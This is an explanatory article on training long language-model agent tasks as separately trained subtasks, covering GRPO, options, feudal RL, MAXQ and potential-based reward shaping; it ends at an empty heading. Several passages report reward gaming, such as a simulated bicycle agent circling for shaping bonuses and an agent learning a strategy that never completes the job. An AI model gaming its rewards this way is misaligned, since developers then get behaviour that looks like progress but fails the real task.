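# Training long agent tasks as separately trained subtasks

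## Why train a long task in parts, and what does that mean?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the state of its surroundings, takes an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and acts again. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a training program rewards the attempts that succeed. This works well when successes are common and come soon after the decisions that produced them, but on a task that lasts hours, successes may be rare, and each comes long after most of the decisions behind it. One remedy is to cut the long task into subtasks, each with its own start, end and test of success, and train on those. Researchers do this in several quite different ways, most of which they call "decomposition".

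### How an agent learns from reward

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, set out the standard description for language-model agents. At each turn the agent receives a state, for example a directory listing or an error message, and produces an action, which is a piece of text. The environment returns a number, the reward, along with the next state. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, and its record of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In this setting the policy is simply the language model, with parameters θ, and training looks for the θ that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

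J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Many agent tasks use an outcome reward, meaning that every reward is zero except the last, which is 1 if the finished work passes its check and 0 if it fails.

Nobody shows the model what it should have done. A policy-gradient method instead raises or lowers the probability of what the model did do. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, write the update for each token (a word or fragment of a word) as

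Δθ = E[∇ log π(token | text so far) × A]

The first factor gives the direction to move the parameters to make the token more likely. The second, A, is the advantage, which measures how much better the decision turned out than the average expected in that situation. A positive advantage makes the token more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The average is hard to know. PPO, an older method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes less compute because it does not need this network. GRPO runs the model several times on the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. The advantage of each rollout is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight succeed,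 with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If an agent reads the right log file and then wastes forty turns before succeeding, training makes it more likely to do both. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions deserve the reward or the blame, and GRPO with an outcome reward does not attempt it within a rollout.

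GRPO also needs the rollouts in a group to earn different rewards. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of such a silent group as p^G + (1−p)^G, for G rollouts that each succeed with probability p. They applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. Another training method, *DAPO* (2025), discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This keeps each update useful, but generating the discarded rollouts still takes compute.

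### How long the tasks have become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, not the agent. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR published newer evaluations in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with the length doubling roughly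 every 3.6 months. These figures describe tasks with checkable results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports weaker results on tasks that need judgment, where reinforcement learning is harder to apply because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

### A job of ten stages

An agent moving an online shop to a new database might have to work through ten stages, such as reading the old schema, designing the new one, writing a migration script, converting the data and rewriting the queries. The job succeeds only if every stage does. If each stage succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job with k stages succeeds with probability p^k.

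An agent that succeeds at each stage 90% of the time completes the ten-stage job 34.9% of the time. At 50% per stage, it completes the job once in 1,024 attempts. A group of eight rollouts then contains a success only about 0.8% of the time, so GRPO learns nothing from more than 99% of groups. If the trainer rewarded each stage separately, the same agent would succeed in half its attempts, and only about 0.8% of groups would give GRPO nothing to learn from because all eight attempts had the same result.

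At a 90% success rate per stage, the comparison reverses. Only about 3% of whole-job groups give no training signal, compared with 43% of single-stage groups, where all eight rollouts succeed. Splitting the job no longer helps by supplying a missing signal, but it can still improve credit assignment. If the agent attempts every stage regardless of earlier mistakes, about six in ten failed jobs contain only one failed stage, and an outcome reward penalizes the nine successful stages along with it.

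Fu and colleagues reach a similar result for the policy gradient in general. They consider a task with n intermediate points, each of which the model reaches with probability p once it has reached the points before it. Under an outcome reward, the update's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to p^(n/2). With ten points and a p of 50%, this factor is 1/32, and every two additional points halve it.

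They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on synthetic mathematics problems of increasing length. On problems of length 8, GRPO with an outcome reward raised the success rate from 13.4% to 68.4%. The model reached 65.2% when a judge model instead rewarded each segment for its progress along a reference solution. At length 16 the outcome reward barely helped, raising the success rate from 5.6% to 8.4%, while the segment rewards raised it to 41.5%. This evidence comes from one small model on artificial problems, and Fu and colleagues leave long agentic coding tasks to future work.

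The formula p^k also simplifies what happens in a real job. An agent that notices a broken script can go back and repair it, which raises the chance of success above p^k. Stages can also fail together, for instance when the agent misreads the old schema and every stage that relies on that reading fails.

### Three meanings of decomposition

An agent can split a task while it runs, without changing its parameters. Either the agent or a second model writes a list of subgoals, which are intermediate objectives that each guide several turns, and the agent works through them. *HIPIF* (2026) argues that earlier systems that use prompts to guide the model towards subgoals are unreliable on complex long tasks, because their designers wrote the prompts by hand, without feedback from the environment. In the database job, a good list might raise p. But if p stays at 50% and the only reward comes at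 the end, the trainer still gets only one success in 1,024 attempts.

Splitting the reward changes how the agent is trained. The agent still does the whole job, but it earns a subtask reward for each stage it completes, regardless of how it does on the rest. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of splitting, separately. Proprietary models plan subgoals while the agent runs, and a training method called MiRA rewards the agent for reaching milestones. MiRA raised the success rate of the open model Gemma3-12B from 6.4% to 43.0%. The two kinds of splitting can also depend on each other. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a list of subtasks in natural language is not enough for an agent to learn them without denser rewards, and that language models struggle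 to write a reward function for a long task that hasn't been divided.

Training the parts separately goes further than splitting the reward. Each stage becomes its own training problem, perhaps with its own model, and gets no gradient from the result of the whole job. The practical difference is where rollouts start. With a split reward, the agent always starts at stage one. If each stage needs the one before it and the chance p of completing a stage is 50%, the agent reaches stage ten in only one rollout out of 512, so it rarely has a chance to earn the reward for that stage. Separate training starts stage ten from a prepared state with the first nine stages already complete. Someone has to supply those states, and they may not resemble the ones the agent would produce by completing the earlier stages itself.

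How much this matters depends on how strongly the stages depend on each other. Fu and colleagues analysed two extremes with a reward at every turn. In one, the model solves n unrelated arithmetic puzzles, and the signal-to-noise ratio improves with the square root of n. In the other, it applies n operations to a matrix, each using the previous result, and the ratio stays flat as n grows. Both results are far better than exponential decay, but only the unrelated puzzles give the model practice on every part in every rollout.

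*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate solution to the problem of starting points. It trains a single agent and tracks the set of states from which the agent can already finish reliably. The method extends this set backward along trajectories known to succeed, and only later to states off those paths. The same policy learns both parts of the problem, receiving one advantage for reaching a more solvable state and another for completing the task from there.

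### From joint to separate training

Training arrangements differ in what they update and in how much the result of the whole job influences each part.

| Arrangement | What training updates | Reward that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, outcome reward | The whole model | The result of the whole job, equally for every token |
| One agent with subgoals | The whole model, as planner and as executor | The result of the whole job, divided among subgoals and turns, sometimes with subtask rewards added |
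| Trained orchestrator, frozen subagents | The orchestrator only | The result of the whole job |
| Fully separate training | Each component on its own subtask | Subtask rewards only |

*HiPER* is an example of one agent with subgoals. At every turn, a single language model writes whether to keep or switch the current subgoal, the subgoal itself, and the next action. The subgoal is what classical theory calls an option, an action that lasts for several steps. Each of the three decisions has its own advantage, and all of them update the same model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Peng and colleagues report 97.4% success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and 83.3% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. These results are 6.6 and 8.3 points above the best earlier method. They train both levels together because the subgoal determines which actions make sense, and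 the quality of those actions determines whether the subgoal was worth setting.

An orchestrator is a model that splits a task, delegates the parts to subagents and combines the results. The subagents are model instances too, usually each with its own context (the text it can see). If the developers freeze the subagents, so that training does not update them, the outcome reward applies only to the orchestrator's decisions, perhaps ten delegations rather than several hundred turns. That makes credit assignment easier, but does not by itself make successes more common. If a job needs all ten subagents to succeed, and each succeeds half the time with no retries, only one job in 1,024 succeeds. If each subagent succeeds 90% of the time, about one job in three does. Training is joint if the developers also update the subagents, with the result of the whole job in their reward.

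Fully separate training removes the shortage, because the model already solves each of the ten stages half the time. But the reward never measures whether the parts fit together. A migration script can pass its own tests and still use column names that don't match the rewritten queries. If separate training brought every stage to 99%, the formula would give a working shop 90.4% of the time, but only if each stage performed as well on the output of the other nine as on the prepared states it trained on.

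## How does reinforcement learning represent a subtask?

In the standard description of reinforcement learning, every action lasts one step. It has no unit for a stage like "convert the data" in the database job, which might take an agent forty turns and might fail halfway. Researchers in the 1990s proposed several ways to add longer units. The best known of these units is the option. Sutton, Precup and Singh proposed it in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), where they looked for the smallest extension of the standard framework that would allow actions of varying length. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes options as the most widely used formalism for such actions.

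### What an option consists of

Formally, an option is a triple (I, π, β):

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The internal policy π gives the probability of each action while the option runs.
- The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

Sutton and colleagues use the example of opening a door. The option may start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. For the database job, "convert the data" might start in any state where a migration script exists, and end when every row has arrived or the script has crashed. The initiation set and the termination condition also limit the states the policy has to handle. For example, a robot's policy for docking with its charger only needs to work where the charger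 is in sight.

An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step, so an agent can choose both single actions and longer options from one list. A higher-level policy picks an option, the agent follows that option's internal policy until the option ends, and the higher-level policy picks again. *OneDemo* (2026) uses the standard name for this scheme, call-and-return execution.

To give up on an option after fifty steps, an agent has to know how long the option has been running, which the current state may not show. Sutton and colleagues therefore allow an option's policy and termination condition to depend on anything that has happened since the option began, but nothing before it.

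### Why options give a semi-Markov decision process

In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A semi-Markov decision process also allows actions to take different amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues prove that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process.

A semi-Markov decision process needs a set of states and a set of actions. For each state and action, it also needs an expected reward and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. The original problem supplies the states, and the options serve as the actions. Once an option has started in state s, its policy and the environment respond only to what happens from then on. The total reward, final state and duration therefore depend on s and the chosen option, not on how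 the agent got to s.

Methods for semi-Markov decision processes already existed, so researchers could apply them to options directly. They rest on an equation for Q(s,o), the value of starting option o in state s and choosing the best available options afterwards:

Q(s,o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)·r_k + γ^k · max Q(s′,o′)]

Here k is the number of steps the option takes, s′ is the state where it ends, and the maximum runs over the options o′ available there. Suppose an option takes four steps, each with a reward of −1, γ is 0.9, and the best option in the final state is worth 10. The steps contribute −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 = −3.439. The final state contributes 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561, so the option is worth about 3.12. An option that reached the same state in two steps would be worth 6.2, because it would collect fewer negative rewards and the 10 would be discounted less.

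The agent has to estimate these values. In the simplest learning method, it waits for an option to end, computes the quantity inside the brackets from what happened, and moves its estimate of Q(s,o) part of the way towards the result. The upper level then has to assign credit to only a few decisions, as an orchestrator does when its subagents are frozen.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the benefit on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They supplied eight options, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. They computed the value of every cell by working backward from a goal in one of the hallways. Accurate values spread by one cell per round of computation with single steps, but by a whole room with the hallway options, which covered the grid in two rounds.

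In the same example, when the goal was in the middle of a room, no hallway option ended there, so planning with those options alone could not solve the task. Adding the single-step actions back fixed this. In general, the best policy that uses only a given set of options can be worse than the best policy overall, and further training at the upper level cannot close this gap.

### Leaving an option early

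Running every option to its end is often wasteful, because another option may become better partway through. Sutton and colleagues let the agent compare, at every step, the value of continuing with the value of choosing again from the current state. If choosing again has the higher value, the agent interrupts the option.

In the example above, continuing is worth 6.2 after two of the four steps. If another option available at that point is worth 7, the agent should switch, which raises the value at the start from 3.12 to 3.77.

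Interrupting an option when switching is worth at least as much as continuing cannot make the agent worse off. Suppose the agent interrupts one option and then runs every later option to completion, as it did before. Its behaviour is unchanged until the switch, and from then on it receives at least as much as it would have by continuing, so the total cannot fall. The same reasoning applies to interrupting every later option. If there is any chance of reaching a state where switching is strictly better, the value strictly rises.

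Sutton and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with seven landmarks, where each option heads straight for one landmark. The best route that visited each chosen landmark took 600 steps. With interruption, the agent could turn toward the next landmark before reaching the current one, and it took 474 steps. The best possible route took 425. The improvement required almost no extra computation, because the agent had already worked out the values. However, the guarantee assumes that those values are correct, and an agent that overestimates the alternative can abandon a good option for a worse one.

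### Where the option's policy comes from

The hallway policies in the first experiments were written by hand. Sutton and colleagues also showed how an agent can learn such a policy, by assigning a subgoal value to each state where the option may end. For a hallway option, they gave the target hallway a value of 1 and every other state outside the room a value of 0. Learning the option then becomes its own small reinforcement learning problem. The option is trained separately, because its policy improves at reaching the target hallway whether or not going there helps with the larger task.

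The original work on options took the subgoals as given. Later methods such as option-critic instead train each option's internal policy and termination condition on the reward of the whole task. MAXQ, another framework from the late 1990s, splits the value of the whole task among a hierarchy of subtasks.

### Managers, workers and partial programs

Dayan and Hinton had earlier organised the levels around commands in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). A manager is a learning program that sets a task for the worker below it. That worker may in turn manage a worker of its own, and only the lowest level acts on the world.

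A worker earns reward only for completing the task its manager sets. It gets the full reward even if the manager was wrong to set that task, and nothing if it fails, even if its actions happen to achieve what the manager wanted. In the database job, a worker told to convert the data to a faulty schema would earn full reward for doing so, and the mistake would count against the manager. Rewarding workers this way lets them become competent long before the system as a whole has succeeded at anything. Dayan and Hinton also hide information between levels. A manager sees the world only in as much detail as its own choices require, and a worker does not know what larger task its manager is pursuing.

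Dayan and Hinton tested the feudal system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, in which each manager's region split into four smaller ones. A manager could send the agent to a neighbouring region or order a search of the current one. The feudal system was slower at first than ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for each single move, because many low-level moves failed to carry out the commands. Later it learned much faster. The pattern repeated when they moved the goal, since the workers had already learned how to get around. They warn that they made little effort to tune either system.

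They also describe two weaknesses. Each worker must learn every task its manager might set, including useless ones. Also, a manager sees only coarse regions, while the outcome may depend on the exact square. Its problem may therefore no longer be a Markov decision process, which can make it unsolvable.

Parr and Russell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, instead gave the agent a partly written program. Their hierarchy of abstract machines consists of small routines with four kinds of state. An action state acts on the world, a call state runs another routine, a stop state returns to the caller, and a choice state allows several next steps. The programmer writes everything except the choices, which the agent learns. In a routine for walking down a hallway, for example, the agent might learn at each obstacle whether to back away from it or follow the wall around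 it.

Between choice states the agent has nothing to decide, so Parr and Russell can drop those steps from the problem. This leaves a semi-Markov decision process whose only decisions are the choices the program leaves open. The agent converges on the best policy that the program permits, which may fall short of the best policy overall. On a navigation problem with about 3,600 states, it needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9,000,000. Parr and Russell attribute this speedup to the knowledge they put into the program.

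The two systems differ most in where the reward comes from. A feudal worker learns only from the reward its manager gives it, as in separate training. In Parr and Russell's program, the reward for the whole task trains every choice, even one deep inside a subroutine.

### The same parts in a language-model agent

A subgoal that a language-model agent writes for itself resembles an option, and so does a subtask that an orchestrator delegates.

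| Part of an option | One agent with text subgoals | Delegation to a subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Where it may start | Any turn on which the agent sets a new subgoal | Wherever the subagent's input requirements hold |
| How it acts | The same model acts with the subgoal in its prompt | A model instance acts in its own context, with its own instructions |
| When it ends | The agent decides to switch | The subagent finishes, fails or reaches a limit |
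| What the upper level sees afterwards | The interaction history | Usually only the subagent's final message |

Peng and colleagues' system, HiPER, belongs in the middle column. They use the interruption test as a training signal for the switch decision, comparing the estimated value of choosing a new subgoal with that of keeping the old one.

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) matches the parts of delegation to the parts of a subtask in reinforcement learning. In the paper's system, the main agent's prompt to a subagent works like a call to a routine. A written input contract specifies what the subagent needs and serves as the initiation set. An instruction file serves as the policy, and an output contract, which specifies what the subagent must return, serves as the termination condition.

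They tested whether these parts matter on 64 tasks from SkillsBench, a collection of long agent tasks. An agent could either load a set of instructions into its own context or delegate the work to a subagent that had them. With the benchmark's human-written instructions, which rarely specify inputs or outputs, loading worked at least as well as delegating for every model. With step-by-step instructions and explicit contracts, delegating worked better, especially for smaller models. However, a model had written this second set from successful attempts at the same tasks, and its content also differed from the first set's. The experiment therefore shows that such packages suit subagents, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the contracts.

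Other systems adapt the triple. In *ScopeAct* (2026), a paper on agents that operate mobile phones, a delegation contract specifies the subgoal and when control returns. The component pursuing the subgoal keeps a record of its actions since the delegation began, much like an option that depends on its own history. *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth part, a verifier that checks the result. Its main agent stores successful subagents in a library and reuses them on later tasks, without changing any model's weights. On 150 software repair tasks, this system solved 60.3%, against 49.3% for a simple single-agent loop and 57.3% for a stronger one. The reported uncertainty is about 8 points either way, so the lead over the stronger system could easily be chance.

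### Where the match fails

The classical theory assumes a fixed set of options, small enough for the agent to compare them all. If subgoals are written as text, the maximum in the value equation would have to be taken over every sentence the model could write, so in practice the model generates one subgoal and acts on it. For this reason, Peng and colleagues say that HiPER does not apply the options framework unchanged.

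An instruction such as "Convert the data" also doesn't fix a policy, because each training update can change what the model does when it reads those words. The higher level is then learning to choose among options that keep changing. A growing library like that of Wu and colleagues causes a similar difficulty even with frozen models, because each new entry changes the set of options and so defines a new decision process. Their subagents can also run in parallel, whereas call-and-return execution assumes one option at a time.

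Another problem is that a language-model agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, because its state includes a long history of commands and outputs. An agent in the four-room grid can average over many visits to the same cell, but a language-model agent must carry over estimates from similar histories. Shortening the history makes states easier to compare, but may remove information that affects what happens next. Delegation shortens the history by design. For example, two subagents can both report "data converted" when one of them has silently dropped a column, and the orchestrator cannot tell the resulting states apart. Dayan and Hinton foresaw this difficulty for managers that see only coarse regions.

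Learned termination can fail too. Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, retrained HiPER with the small model Qwen3-0.6B. By the end of training, the agent replaced a one-turn-old subgoal on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. At other times it kept subgoals too long. In the 1999 theory, frequent switching does no harm if the values are correct. Here the values are estimates, and a subgoal that lasts one turn no longer coordinates actions across turns.

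Hamidi and colleagues added a small penalty for switching subgoals too soon and another for keeping one too long. Subgoals then lasted about four turns on average in ALFWorld and three in WebShop. Success in ALFWorld rose from 83.3% to 91.4%, although with three training runs per method, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.2 to 16 points. Peng and colleagues, who trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, had reported that their agent switched often early in ALFWorld training and then learned to keep a subgoal for several turns. The instability may therefore be a weakness of very small models, but neither group tested this by comparing models of different sizes.

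## When does maximising subtask rewards also maximise the whole task's reward?

An agent can start and stop every subtask at the right moment and still do badly overall, because a subtask's reward may favour a way of completing it that hurts the whole task. In the database job, the quickest schema to write that passes its own check may double the work of every later stage. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) works out when this happens. Its method, MAXQ, splits the value of a task among its subtasks, which shows what a subtask's own reward leaves out.

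### How MAXQ splits a task's value

A MAXQ subtask consists of a test for when it ends, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward, which is an extra reward that depends on the state in which the subtask ends. The programmer writes the hierarchy of subtasks, and the agent learns a policy for each one.

Suppose the agent is working on task i, reaches state s and calls subtask a. The value of that call has two parts:

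Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)

V(a,s) is the reward the agent expects to collect while subtask a runs, starting from state s. C(i,s,a), the completion term, is the reward it expects from the rest of task i after a ends, discounted for the time a took. Subtask a may call subtasks of its own, so V(a,s) splits in the same way, down to single actions.

In Dietterich's example, a taxi moves on a grid of 25 squares. Each action has a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger adds 20. In one state, the taxi is one square south of the passenger, and the ride to the destination takes seven moves. The whole task calls "get the passenger", which calls "navigate", which calls "north". The move north is worth −1 and completes the navigation, so the completion term for navigation is 0. The completion term for getting the passenger is −1, because the taxi must still pick the passenger up. The completion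 term for the whole task is 12, because seven moves and a drop-off remain, at −1 each, and the delivery adds 20. The value of the whole task from this state is the sum, −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

The completion term depends on the state in which the subtask ends. If training rewards only the subtask's own part, V(a,s), it does not favour end states that make the rest of the task easier.

### Two doors

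Dietterich distinguishes hierarchically optimal policies from recursively optimal ones. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of all policies that fit the given hierarchy. Separate training aims for a recursively optimal policy, under which the agent performs each subtask as well as it can, given its policies for the smaller subtasks within that subtask, but ignores the larger task that the subtask belongs to.

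In a simplified version of one of Dietterich's mazes, maximising a subtask's reward doesn't maximise the whole task's reward. A robot must leave a room and reach a goal outside, and each step gives a reward of -1. Door A is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the goal, while door B is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal.

| | Door A | Door B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the room, V | −3 | −5 |
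| Reaching the goal afterwards, C | −12 | −4 |
| Whole task, Q | −15 | −9 |

If the trainer rewards "leave the room" only for speed, the robot takes door A and needs 15 steps in all, while the best route takes 9. The robot's policy is recursively optimal, because no quicker way out of the room exists and the robot then follows the shortest path from door A. More training on either subtask would therefore not shorten the route.

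If the subtask reward includes the value of the exit state, maximising it also maximises the whole task's reward. With a pseudo-reward of −12 at door A and −4 at door B, leaving by A is worth −15 and leaving by B is worth −9, so the robot chooses B. Only the difference between the two values affects the choice, but it has to be about right. From this starting square, any advantage for door B above 2 is enough. From a square 1 step from A and 7 from B, door B is still better, with a total of 11 steps rather than 13, but an advantage of 3 would send the robot to A.

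To set these values, the trainer must know how well the agent will do from every state in which the subtask might end, which is most of what the agent was supposed to learn. Dietterich describes an earlier method by Dean and Lin that starts with guessed values, solves the subtasks, computes the exit values that the resulting policy produces, and repeats with those values. Dean and Lin proved that this converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the hierarchy repeatedly may take as long as solving the undivided task. Dietterich used a cruder rule, with a pseudo-reward of 0 for any end state that meets the subtask's goal and a large penalty, such as −100, for any other. This worked well on his test problems, though it gives the same pseudo-reward for leaving by door A as for leaving by door B.

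The gap disappears if a subtask can end in only one state, because without discounting the completion term is then the same however the agent gets there. Dietterich says earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because they had mostly studied such subtasks. Subtasks for language-model agents rarely have a single end state. For example, many different migration scripts can pass the same tests.

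### What the weaker standard offers

A policy for leaving by the nearest door works wherever the goal is, but a hierarchically optimal policy must take the goal's location into account because the best door depends on it. Recursive optimality therefore lets an agent reuse a subtask in many larger tasks and ignore information that does not affect the subtask.

In Dietterich's experiments on a navigation task with 100 squares, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as ordinary Q-learning when each subtask ignored irrelevant information, and much more slowly when it did not. Q-learning's final routes were still about one step shorter on average. On a maze from Parr's work on partial programs, MAXQ learned about ten times as fast as Q-learning. However, Dietterich judged that his hand-written policy for the maze, which used the context of each subtask, was surely better than any recursively optimal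 one.

A subtask's goal is easy to misspecify. In the same maze, Dietterich had to define "leave the hallway" as entering a different intersection from the one where the agent started. Otherwise, the agent would have learned to take one step back, the easiest way to leave. Parr and Russell's method avoids this error because stepping back does not help earn the whole task's reward.

MAXQ also keeps pseudo-rewards from affecting higher-level decisions. For each subtask, the agent learns two completion terms. It uses the first, which includes the pseudo-reward, to choose actions inside that subtask. The level above uses the second, which is learned from real rewards only. Without this separation, higher-level decisions would count pseudo-rewards as progress on the real task.

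### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A trainer can instead add subtask rewards to the outcome reward and train one policy on the sum. The sum is then the objective, and the policy that maximises it may not be the best one for the original task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The trainer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, such as an estimate of progress. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

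F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted extra rewards over a rollout of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T·Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1)·Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every term in between cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence its starting state. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters in practice because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

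Klassen illustrates an unsafe bonus with a bicycle that loses 1 for each step and gains 100 at the goal. If the trainer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than arriving. With a potential that rises by 3 at each position closer to the goal, a step back loses a further 3. Going forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm had met this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

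Giving a bonus only once prevents such loops, but it can still change which trajectory gets the most reward, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out. In the two-door example, a single bonus of 10 for passing through door A would bring that route's total reward to −5, compared with −9 for door B.

If episodes are finite, every terminal state must have zero potential, according to a 2017 result by Grześ that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites. Suppose the trainer of the database agent sets Φ to 0.2 for each completed stage, with no discounting. One strategy always completes nine stages and never the tenth. Another completes all ten stages half the time and none the other half. If the agent keeps its gains when the job ends, the first strategy earns 1.8 and the second earns 1.5 on average, including the outcome reward, so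 the agent would learn the strategy that never produces a working shop. If the potential returns to zero at the end, this cancels the gains, and the strategies earn 0 and 0.5.

In GRPO, all rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so potential-based rewards add the same −Φ(s₀) to each rollout's total. The group mean shifts by the same amount, so every advantage is unchanged, and a group whose rollouts all earned the same reward still has zero advantages. Potential-based rewards can therefore help only if the training method uses them step by step. *PGPO* (2026) does this by estimating potentials from group statistics and turning the change in potential across each step into an advantage.

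Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Q-values based on the potential. A good potential therefore speeds up learning and a poor one slows it, but neither changes the best policy. The trainer may also revise the potential during training.

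Other extra rewards don't have this guarantee. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any change besides adding potential differences or rescaling the original reward can lead to a worse policy, unless the trainer knows more about the task. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) applies this to Eureka and Text2Reward, two systems in which a language model writes the reward function. Neither uses only potential differences, so a badly written reward can change which policy is best. Some methods for training orchestrators use an unrestricted bonus but reduce it to zero by the end of training, leaving only the outcome reward. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for language-model agents, proves the telescoping result for its own setting but sets every potential to zero in its experiments and rewards only the final result.

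### Why the guarantee does not cover separate training

The easiest potential to learn from is the true value of each state under the best policy. In the two-door example, this value is −9 at the start, −12 at door A and −4 at door B. Leaving by A then earns −3 − 12 + 9 = −6, and leaving by B earns −5 − 4 + 9 = 0. The penalty for leaving by A equals the six steps that door wastes. This correction is the same as Dietterich's exit values, up to a constant.

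If the robot trains on the whole route, the potentials at the doors cancel, so door B remains the best choice even when the potentials are wrong. If it trains only on leaving the room, the episode ends at the door and the exit potential stays in the total, so a wrong value can send the robot to the wrong door. Setting both exit potentials to zero would satisfy the theorem, but the policy it preserves would then be the best one for leaving the room quickly, which takes door A. A separately trained subtask therefore needs exit values that at least rank the possible results correctly.

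### Learning a local reward that agrees with the whole

The problem recurs in systems built from several language models. *PARM* (2026) observes that a stage's output can score highly with a reward model and still be a poor choice for the whole task. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict which outputs will help overall in compound AI systems, where components such as language models, search tools and model selectors pass results to one another. Each component gets a local reward function, which scores its output given its input. The global reward scores the system's final result.

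They call a local reward aligned if, for any input x and any two outputs y⁺ and y⁻ of component k,

r_k(x,y⁺) ≥ r_k(x,y⁻) implies E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻]

Here r_k is the local reward and R is the global reward. The expectation is over the random behaviour of all downstream components, which use the output directly or indirectly. Alignment requires only that the local reward rank outputs in the same order as the expected global reward, so it does not have to predict the global reward's size.

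To collect training data, Optimas runs the system up to component k and samples two candidate outputs. It runs the downstream components with each candidate and averages the global rewards, which is a Monte Carlo estimate of the expectation. The candidate with the higher average becomes y⁺ and the other becomes y⁻. The local reward model then learns from these pairs by minimising

L = −E[log σ(r_k(x,y⁺) − r_k(x,y⁻))]

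The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 if the model scores both outputs equally, 0.13 if the better output scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. In Dietterich's method, the programmer had to guess how good each result would be for the rest of the task, whereas Optimas estimates this from what happens when the system continues.

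Once each component has a local reward, Optimas can improve it with a suitable method. It applies reinforcement learning to model weights, searches over prompts, and samples settings such as the number of documents to retrieve. It keeps a change only if the global reward rises on a small validation set. The components thus optimise local rewards, but the whole task's result still influences training through the labels and the validation test.

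### Why local rewards go out of date

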